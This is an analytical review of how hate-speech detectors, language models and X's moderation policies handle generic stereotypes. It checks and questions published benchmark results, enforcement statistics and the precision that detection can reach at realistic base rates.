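Some posts are hard to judge without knowing what they refer to, so researchers have asked language models to explain them. Cheremetiev and colleagues had a 2023 model, Llama 2, write up to 150 words of neutral background for each tweet in Latent Hatred. They then gave a BERT-type classifier both the tweet and the background. Macro-F1 rose from 77.1 to 77.3, which is well within the variation between training runs.

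Brook and Markov (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection*, got a larger gain with Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model from 2024. They prompted it for background facts and any implicit meaning or sarcasm, without mentioning hate speech. A small classifier then classified each tweet using both the tweet and this background. The table shows macro-F1 on Latent Hatred for classifying tweets as hateful or not, and F1 for recognising the stereotype category among hateful tweets.

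| Method | Hateful or not | Stereotype category |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet alone | 72 | 57 |
| Tweet with Wikipedia descriptions of names | 70 | 52 |
| Tweet with entries from ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts | 74 | 56 |
| Tweet with Gemini's background, as one text | 73 | 61 |
| Tweet with Gemini's background, as separate vectors | 75 | 57 |
| Gemini's own verdict | 70 | 39 |

Adding Wikipedia descriptions made the results worse, partly because the software that looked them up made mistakes. In a tweet about Donald Trump's foreign workers, it explained "trump" as a playing card. Gemini avoided this by using the whole tweet. But the version that best separated hateful from harmless tweets did not improve results on stereotypes, and the version that improved them by four points gained only one point overall.

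The background also caused new errors. The best version made 345 errors that the tweet-only classifier had avoided, missing 158 hateful tweets and flagging 187 harmless ones, although it corrected more errors than it introduced. One tweet warned that becoming a "groyper", a follower of a white nationalist movement, ruins people's lives. Gemini's explanation of the movement referred repeatedly to white supremacy, and the classifier flagged the warning as hate. A long neutral explanation can also cause the classifier to miss an openly hateful tweet. The explanations averaged 78 tokens (words or pieces of words), against 17 for the tweets.

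These gains were all measured on the corpus that supplied the training tweets, and the results for ImpCon and NV-Embed show that such scores are a poor guide to performance on other data. Some of the labels are also doubtful. Brook and Markov found a tweet about more Israeli Jews moving to Berlin, probably a link to a news report, labelled as a stereotype.

The method is also expensive because every post needs a call to a language model. Generating 78 tokens of background costs more than generating a "yes" or "no", so it is worthwhile only if it improves enough on the language model's own classification. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it did so by five points. On a set of misogynous memes, however, Gemini's own classification scored 86 and the best classifier with background scored 85. As models improve, using them to classify posts directly will probably be a better use of the money.

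Real context may matter more than generated context. Brook and Markov cite an experiment by Menini and colleagues, who had annotators relabel tweets from Founta's dataset after seeing the surrounding conversation. The share labelled abusive fell from 18% to 10%. If the same holds for generics, some of the tweets that classifiers seem to miss in single-tweet tests are ones that readers of the thread would not call abusive. However, adding the conversation to a classifier's input lowered its score.

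### Definitions and reasoning steps

Prompts can also include a definition of hate speech or tell the model to reason before it answers. In the October 2026 comparison, adding a dataset's definition worsened results as often as it improved them. Reasoning steps also have a mixed record. HARE, a method from 2023, trains a classifier on step-by-step explanations that a language model wrote. After training on Social Bias Frames, its two versions reached accuracies of 68.1% and 70.0% on DynaHate, compared with 68.8% for the frozen embedding model Stella, which used no explanations.

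Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When to Invoke*, use reasoning to make a model's scores more consistent across groups, but only when the scores look inconsistent. Their method, FairToT, swaps the group in a sentence for several others in turn and asks the model how likely each version is to be implicit hate. If a risk score based on the differences reaches 0.35, FairToT prompts the model again to judge the sentence without regard to the group and to keep the probabilities within 0.02 of one another. In the paper's illustration, scores of 0.88, 0.69 and 0.82 for Black people, white people and immigrants become 0.72, 0.71 and 0.73.

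By the paper's formula, the spread in that illustration adds only about 0.01 to the risk score. The rest would have to come from inconsistency on other sentences, so differences of this size may often go uncorrected. The saving is also smaller than it sounds, because the model must score a version for every group before the program can decide whether to run the second prompt.

This aim is questionable for stereotypes. Equal scores across groups make sense for "should not be allowed to live here", the paper's example, but not for "work in finances", which Lommel's raters found offensive when said about Jews but not about women.

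### Stereotypes, their opposites and plain facts

A detector that reacts to group names needs training on harmless sentences that contain them. *Detecting Stereotypes and Anti-stereotypes the Correct Way Using Social Psychological Underpinnings* (Shejole and Bhattacharyya, 2025) introduces StereoDetect, a dataset built for this purpose. The paper defines a stereotype by the group, the attribute, the relation between them, and the society that holds the belief. The society matters because a claim can be a stereotype in one country and unfamiliar in another. The relation matters because changing "love" to "hate" can reverse a claim about the same group and attribute.

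The dataset has 9,112 sentences, divided almost equally among five classes.

| Class | What it contains | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotype | An overgeneralisation that a society widely accepts | 1,784 |
| Anti-stereotype | An overgeneralisation that the society doesn't expect, such as "Football players are weak" | 1,821 |
| Neutral, with a group | A statement that names a group without overgeneralising | 1,831 |
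| Neutral, without a group | A statement about something else | 1,876 |
| Bias | Prejudice for or against people | 1,800 |

Shejole and Bhattacharyya found that language models with fewer than 10 billion parameters often confused anti-stereotypes with stereotypes or with neutral statements. Confusing them with stereotypes suggests that the models can detect a sweeping claim about a group but not whether anyone believes it. A moderator might not mind that error, because an unfamiliar generalisation can still offend, as the invented ones in Wiegand and Ruppenhofer's study did. Confusing them with neutral statements is worse, because a sweeping claim would pass as a fact.

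The neutral sentences are probably too easy to classify, however. Many come from Wikipedia and are about topics such as the origin of a religion, the income of a profession or the meaning of "White" as a racial category. A model can separate these from "Producers are usually creepy" by their encyclopedic tone, the same shortcut that may have inflated scores on Lommel's sentences. A neutral sentence such as "Muslims pray in the direction of Mecca" would be a harder test.

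Shejole and Bhattacharyya also argue that a stereotype detector should decline to answer about groups missing from its training data, because a sentence alone doesn't reveal what a society believes about them. Detecting overgeneralisation doesn't require that knowledge, so a system could use one component to recognise sweeping claims about any group and another to identify known stereotypes about particular groups.

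### Do language models reason soundly about generics?

Judging a generic requires knowing what follows from it. Somebody who accepts "Birds fly" can conclude that Tweety the bird flies, but has to withdraw the conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin. Logicians call such conclusions defeasible. Kirkpatrick and Sterken tested 28 language models released up to 2025, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, on 20 patterns of defeasible reasoning, with 20 examples of each. In one example, the models were expected to answer that "Adults have driving licenses" and the fact that Mary has none support the defeasible conclusion that Mary isn't an adult.

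Several of the strongest models did well, but results varied widely between models and prompts. A few worked examples helped some models modestly. Asking for step-by-step reasoning was more harmful than helpful, lowering accuracy by an average of 11 points among models that had scored above 75% without it, though the effect differed greatly by model. Most models also either failed to separate defeasible conclusions from strictly logical ones or treated generics as statements about every member of the group.

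The correct answers come from experts in logic, and ordinary people resist some of these answers. A model that disagrees with the experts may therefore still understand a generic as a typical Twitter reader would. The test also deliberately excludes background knowledge, which moderators need a lot of.

Reading generics as universal claims is the more worrying error for moderation, because Lommel's raters objected to facts about their groups more than twice as often when the sentences included "all". A model that adds the word in its interpretation could therefore flag many harmless statements about a group. It might also catch more of the hostile generics, in which case a test using only abusive posts would show an improvement.

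## Observation of Twitter: how common generics are and what enforcement counts

Most of the tests so far used sentences that researchers had chosen or written, so they can't show how often people on Twitter post generics about groups. To count these generics, Peters and Ojea Quintana collected about 1.5 million English tweets about political, gender and ethnic groups in March 2023, in small batches from random times in 2022. They reserved 50,000 for training and dropped 398,556 that concerned more than one of the three kinds of group. They ran their best classifier, the compact version of BERT trained on 8,000 labelled texts, on the remaining 1,071,265 tweets.

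Philosophers and linguists often call generics ubiquitous, so the researchers tested the prediction that most of these tweets would contain one. The classifier found a generic in only 22.4%. A second model classified each tweet's tone as positive, neutral or negative.

| Group | Tweets | Share with a generic | Negative share of those generics | Negative generics as a share of all tweets about the group |
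|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 684,526 | 21.2% | 80.5% | 17.0% |
| Ethnic | 211,344 | 29.8% | 72.7% | 21.7% |
| Gender | 175,395 | 18.2% | 50.1% | 9.1% |
| All | 1,071,265 | 22.4% | 74.4% | 16.6% |

Tweets with generics were negative more often than the other tweets in the sample (74% against 62%). The researchers had predicted that negative generics would be most common about political groups, because people seem to feel freer to insult political opponents than ethnic minorities, and they conclude that the data support this. Political groups accounted for 65% of the negative generics (the researchers give 48.6%, but that is a share of all generics, not just negative ones), but they also accounted for 64% of the tweets in the sample. A tweet about an ethnic group was more likely to contain a negative generic than one about a political group (see the last column of the table).

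Peters and Ojea Quintana see the 22.4% figure as evidence against the claim that generics are everywhere, since earlier studies found them in 70 to 90% of scientific articles. But an article has far more sentences than a tweet. If one sentence in a hundred were generic in both, 78% of 150-sentence articles would contain at least one generic, compared with 2% of two-sentence tweets. Generics may well be more common per sentence in tweets about groups than in scientific articles.

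Tweets with generics also got more likes and retweets, but the differences were tiny. The effect size *r*, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.011 for likes and 0.023 for retweets. The published rankings imply that a random tweet with a generic gets more likes than a random tweet without one 50.7% of the time, and more retweets 51.2% of the time, counting ties as half a win. The researchers point out that small effects can add up, which is a fair point for a platform of this size. But knowing that a tweet contains a generic barely helps a moderator predict how far it will spread.

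### How far off the count could be

The classifier had an accuracy of 0.90 and an F1 of 0.72, so the 22.4% could be far off. If 10% of the test texts got the wrong label, an F1 of 0.72 means the classifier correctly found generics in 12.9% of the texts, because 2 × 12.9/(2 × 12.9 + 10) is 0.72. How many of the errors were missed generics and how many were false alarms can't be determined from these scores, and the true share of tweets with generics depends heavily on that split.

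| Errors in the test | Implied true share in the sample |
|---|---|
| All false alarms | 12% |
| Half false alarms, half misses | 25% |
| All misses | 40% |

Peters and Ojea Quintana found false alarms among the tweets their classifier picked out, which rules out the last row. The range is rough because it assumes that the F1 score refers to generics alone and that the test texts resembled the sample. The second assumption is doubtful because a quarter of the labelled texts came from websites such as the BBC's, and another quarter were tweets that earlier versions of the classifier had picked out as generics.

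The search also excluded retweets, replies, tweets with links and tweets that mention another user, so it missed most arguments between users. It had no terms for Muslims, Jews or gay people, three of the four groups in Wiegand and colleagues' collection. In the published query, "women" appears only in combination with another word, such as "white" or "Asian", so "Women fabricate menopausal symptoms" would not have entered the sample.

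Some tweets entered the sample by accident. One example of a generic about a gender group is "Men in white coats", presumably because the search for "white men" matched any tweet containing both words. The political groups include "Nazis", "politicians" and "activists", so hostility to Nazis counts as negativity about a political group.

Moderation may also have affected the sample, since any 2022 tweets that Twitter had removed by March 2023 would be missing. Peters and Ojea Quintana suggest that moderators may have removed more negative tweets about ethnic groups than about political ones. They also found 133 tweets that the platform had marked as sensitive but left up, so moderators had not removed everything they noticed.

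### Most generics are not hate speech

The classifier detected generic sentences, and nobody labelled the million tweets for abuse. The rules for labelling generics were broad. They included recommendations, such as "Democrats Should Be Less Boring", and headlines, such as one reporting that Democrats had expanded their lead in the Senate. Under Wiegand and colleagues' rule, that headline would count as a report of a single event and would not be flagged. The labelling rules also included a tweet about how the war in Ukraine was hurting American trans children. A model that judges tone could easily mark that tweet as negative, although it is sympathetic to the group.

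The rules left out some sentences that people find abusive. They excluded conditionals, for example, but Lommel's raters objected to 61% of the sentences worded like "If you are Jewish, you are successful".

X does not list political affiliation as a protected characteristic, so the generics that might break its rules are mainly the negative ones about ethnic and gender groups. These made up 5.8% of the sample (61,752). Most are probably not abusive. One published example says that white people fear nothing except racial equality, which is a complaint about racism as well as a sweeping claim about a group. The 5.8% is therefore better treated as a rough upper limit on hateful generics about these groups than as an estimate of them.

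### What X forbids

X's full hateful conduct policy, which the company attached to its April 2025 report to California, covers stereotypes in two places. The short list of rules on X's website doesn't mention them.

X's incitement rules prohibit "spreading fearful stereotypes", including claims that members of a protected group are more likely to take part in dangerous or illegal activities. Its example is a sentence saying that all members of a religious group are terrorists. This is an easy case, since Lommel's raters judged sentences with "all" more harshly than bare generics. But saying that members of a group are more likely to do something is a weaker claim than either, so the rule presumably covers bare generics too.

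X's rule on slurs and tropes bans repeatedly aiming them at other people, along with anything else meant to degrade a protected group or reinforce harmful stereotypes about it. This could cover "Women fabricate menopausal symptoms", but a moderator might hesitate if the author posted it only once, tagged nobody or sincerely believes it. The penalties also depend on whether the purpose is to harass or intimidate. X may require the author to remove severe or repeated slurs and tropes, and may limit the visibility of moderate, isolated ones. A flattering stereotype such as "Women make good cooks" would break the rule only if the moderator considered it harmful.

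The policy also relies heavily on user reports. X says it will review and act on reports of accounts that target a person or group, and that it sometimes needs to hear from the target. Someone insulted in a reply sees it in their notifications and can report it, but a generic about women may reach mostly people who agree with it and have little reason to report it.

In a filing covering the end of 2023, X told California that its terms of service don't define "hate speech" or "racism", though it has policies on hateful conduct and abuse. In March 2025, a federal court permanently barred the state from requiring X to report such definitions, and X left that information out of its April 2025 report.

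X's written policy on degrading people and reinforcing stereotypes is broader than Meta's or YouTube's, so it is not the main reason generics would stay up on X. Meta applies the phrase "harmful stereotypes" only to certain dehumanising comparisons. YouTube's *Hate speech policy* covers slurs and stereotypes that incite hatred, so it probably allows many belittling stereotypes.

### What X's enforcement figures count

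The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess their own risks each year. In its assessment, X (2025) describes how it tests automated detection. Before X launches a new machine learning model or heuristic, human reviewers check posts that the system has flagged and must confirm that enough of the flags are correct. After launch, X monitors how often reviewers agree with the system's decisions.

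This procedure measures precision but not recall, because posts the system doesn't flag never reach the reviewers who check its flags. A model that catches every post with a certain slur and no generics could easily pass. To measure recall, X would need people to label a random sample of unflagged posts, and the sample would have to be large because abuse is rare. Trained reviewers also look for violations on their own initiative, but X says these sweeps focus on high-priority categories and major events such as elections.

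X's estimates of how much harmful content exists have the same weakness. To judge the probability of a risk, X looks at how many posts and accounts it took action against under the relevant policies. If its detectors miss a kind of post, the number of actions stays low, and so does the estimated probability. X also looks at user reports, which don't depend on its detectors. Between July 2024 and June 2025, most reports concerned hateful conduct, abuse and harassment, or violent content. X acknowledges that users may not report every kind of violation at the same rate. X blacked out many of the figures in the public version of the assessment, so outsiders can't compare the number of reports with the number of actions.

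X also offers its appeal figures as evidence of accuracy. Between October 2024 and March 2025, it received more than 335,000 reports of illegal content from the EU and found over 120,000 justified. It received 1,952 appeals and reversed 363 decisions. X puts the share of reversed decisions at 0.18%, but 363 out of 120,000 is 0.3%, and 19% of appeals succeeded. Appeals are also poor evidence about what X misses, because people can only appeal decisions, and X makes no decision about a generic that no detector or user has flagged.

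X acknowledges that a post remains eligible for recommendation until its systems flag it. Recommendations are a more serious concern than the small differences in likes and retweets, because X itself shows the post to people who don't follow the author.

X has changed its moderation process in a way that could suit generics. Moderators used to compare a post with the policy and decide whether it was a violation. They now answer a fixed series of questions that lead to the decision, which X hopes will reduce bias. The rule based on events, perpetrators and non-conformist views works in much the same way and would be easy to turn into such questions. But the questions help only with posts that reach a moderator.

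X's separate TERREG report on terrorist content lists large language models among the tools X uses to enforce its rules. The benchmark tests suggest that such models could recognise most plainly worded hostile generics, but only if X runs them on ordinary posts and asks them about stereotypes.

### What a slur count leaves out

The simplest way to measure hate speech on a whole platform is to count the posts that contain a slur from a chosen list and follow the number over time. This is a poor measure of hate speech, though a sensible one of how often people use slurs. Anyone with access to the posts can repeat the count, and unlike a classifier's output, it doesn't change when a company retrains a model.

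Suppose two platforms each have 100,000 abusive posts. The abuse on the first resembles the tweets Founta collected, and the abuse on the second resembles those Waseem and Hovy collected. Going by the shares in the 2021 audit, a count based on a large lexicon of abusive words would include 75,900 of the abusive posts on the first platform and 44,400 on the second. The second would appear to have 42% less abuse, although both have the same amount. A list of only slurs is shorter and would miss more on both.

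Comparing one platform with itself over time can be just as misleading. Suppose users post 10,000 abusive posts about groups in January, and 6,000 of them contain a listed slur. The platform then starts hiding posts that contain those slurs, and in February users write 3,000 of them as generics instead. The slur count falls by half, but there are still 10,000 abusive posts. A company that announced a 50% fall in hate speech would be wrong, though the change might still be an improvement, since slurs can hurt people in a way that a general remark may not.

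Researchers can search for slurs and then use a classifier to discard posts where somebody is quoting a slur or joking with friends. This makes the count more precise, but even a perfect classifier would miss generics that contain no slur, because it is only applied to posts the search found.

Word lists also go out of date unless someone maintains them. Hatebase, the source of Davidson's list, let users submit terms by region and target group, which helped with words that outsiders wouldn't recognise as hateful. It closed in 2022. X updates its keywords partly through discussions with outside organisations, including the French Jewish organisation CRIF and the free-speech group Article 19. Such advice helps with new code words, but any keyword that caught "Women can't drive in the rain" would also flag a great many posts about women, driving or the weather.

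### Perspective API as a measuring instrument

Many researchers have measured abuse with toxicity scores instead of word lists. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study Perspective, Google's toxicity-scoring service. In 50 of them, social scientists used it to measure online discussion, so their findings leave out whatever it missed. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that it systematically misses implicit hate speech that depends on background knowledge. They also cite a study that compared Perspective with human labels of incivility in tweets from members of Congress and found an F1 of at most 0.33 at any threshold.

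Perspective's scores are also easy to misread. Google adjusted them to a dataset in which half of the comments were toxic, a much higher share than on Twitter. If a score of 0.8 is an accurate probability for that dataset, the odds that a comment with that score is toxic are 4 to 1. If only 3% of tweets are toxic, the odds for a tweet with the same score are 4 × 3/97, or about 0.12 to 1, which is a probability of 11%. A researcher who counts every tweet above 0.8 as toxic could therefore overstate toxicity severalfold while still missing most generics.

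Google also retrained the model without announcing every change. Hartmann and colleagues report that other researchers used a later version to rescore a large set of text prompts, originally collected for testing language models. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. A study that scored one year's tweets before an update and the next year's after it could report a fall in toxicity on Twitter that was caused only by the update.

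Perspective is still running in early December 2026, but it closes at the end of the month, and Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* offers no direct help with moving to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can still study those scores, but they won't be able to extend a series of Perspective measurements to tweets from 2027.

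### One abusive post in a hundred

A detector that recognises most hostile generics would still wrongly flag many posts on a real platform, because so many posts are harmless. Suppose that 1% of 1,000,000 posts are abusive generics, and that the detector performs as well as Wiegand and colleagues' rule did on its Twitter test sentences. That rule caught 76% of the abusive sentences and wrongly flagged 32.2% of the harmless ones. The detector would then catch 7,600 of the 10,000 abusive posts and wrongly flag 318,780 of the 990,000 others. Its precision would be 2.3% (7,600 of 326,380 flagged posts). At 20 seconds per post, moderators would need about 1,800 hours to check the flags.

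The same rule had a precision of 75% on the test sentences, because 56% of them were abusive. The detector makes errors at the same rates in both sets, so precision falls to 2.3% only because a smaller share of the posts are abusive.

The real result would probably be less bad, because the rates come from a narrow test set. Every harmless sentence in it paired one of four groups with a negative verb. Most tweets don't do that, so the rule would pass them, and its false alarm rate on ordinary posts should be much lower than 32.2%. The abusive sentences had the same pattern, though, so the rule would probably miss many generics that don't fit it. The table holds recall at 76% and shows the results at lower false alarm rates.

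| Share of harmless posts wrongly flagged | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 32.2% | 318,780 | 2.3% |
| 5% | 49,500 | 13.3% |
| 1% | 9,900 | 43.4% |
| 0.1% | 990 | 88.5% |

For half of its flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about 0.8% of harmless posts. The assumed 1% share of abusive generics may also be too high, since Founta and colleagues put abuse of all kinds at no more than 3% of tweets. If abusive generics made up 0.1% of posts, precision in the bottom row would fall from 88.5% to 43%.

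These numbers may explain why X's launch test probably works against generics. A company that requires most flags to be correct has to raise the threshold until only the clearest cases remain, and these are mostly explicit abuse. A detector of generics would therefore fail the test more often than a detector of slurs, even if nobody at the company had decided that stereotypes are acceptable.

### Remove, restrict or leave

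Those who want platforms to act on generic stereotypes can argue that readers generalise from them and that members of the groups concerned often find them abusive. X also says its policy covers harmful stereotypes. The usual alternative to removal is counterspeech, which X says it wants to promote, but counterspeech works less well against generics than against most false claims because a counterexample doesn't refute a generic.

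Advocates of removal can also question whether platforms are neutral judges. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which people spent less time on social media and saw fewer ads when toxic content was removed from their feeds. A company that leaves such posts up may be protecting its income as well as free expression. But the experiment covered toxic content in general, and a calmly worded stereotype may not hold people's attention in the same way.

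The first argument against removing every flagged post is that it would delete many harmless ones, 42 for each abusive post in the example above. Even with one false alarm per 100 harmless posts, more than half of the removals would be wrong. Many of the posts wrongly removed would be from people who post about their own religion, complain about discrimination, or quote a stereotype in order to oppose it. More accurate detectors would help, but they couldn't settle cases on which people disagree. Lommel's raters often changed their verdict on a claim when the group changed, and two panels from the same group didn't always agree.

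There is also an objection of principle, which would apply even to a perfect detector. Generics are an ordinary way of talking about society, and many political arguments depend on them. Most of the generics that Peters and Ojea Quintana found were about political groups, so a platform that banned sweeping negative claims would have to either include insults to Republicans and Democrats or explain why they deserve less protection than other groups. X takes the second approach by protecting only certain characteristics. That is defensible, since people can change their party more easily than their ethnicity, but moderators must still decide whether a remark about immigrants or feminists concerns a group of people or a political position.

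X usually limits a post's visibility instead of removing it, under a policy it calls "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach". It keeps the post out of search results, recommendations and timelines, and may restrict it to the author's profile. X labels the post, and the author can appeal. Wrongly limiting a post harms the author less than wrongly removing it, so a platform could reasonably accept lower precision for this penalty.

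However, limiting a post's reach is closer to removing it than it sounds. A post that appears in nobody's timeline has few readers, and X may also switch off likes, replies and reposts. People who oppose removal usually recommend that users object to the post instead, but users can't object under it when replies are off. For a stereotype, it would make more sense to stop recommending the post but leave replies open, which would limit the audience without silencing the author or the critics.

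A platform can also leave the post alone and add information. On X, Community Notes contributors can attach context to a misleading post, and the author then earns no advertising revenue from it. A note could work well for a generic that rests on a false statistic, but it would work less well for "Women can't drive in the rain", which cites no evidence to correct.

The best choice probably depends on how the platform found the post. Automatic removal is very hard to justify at all but the lowest error rate in the table. Removal is easier to defend after a user has reported the stereotype and a moderator has read the thread, because the moderator sees far fewer harmless posts and has some idea of what the author meant. But this leaves it to the people who see the post to recognise the stereotype and care enough to report it.
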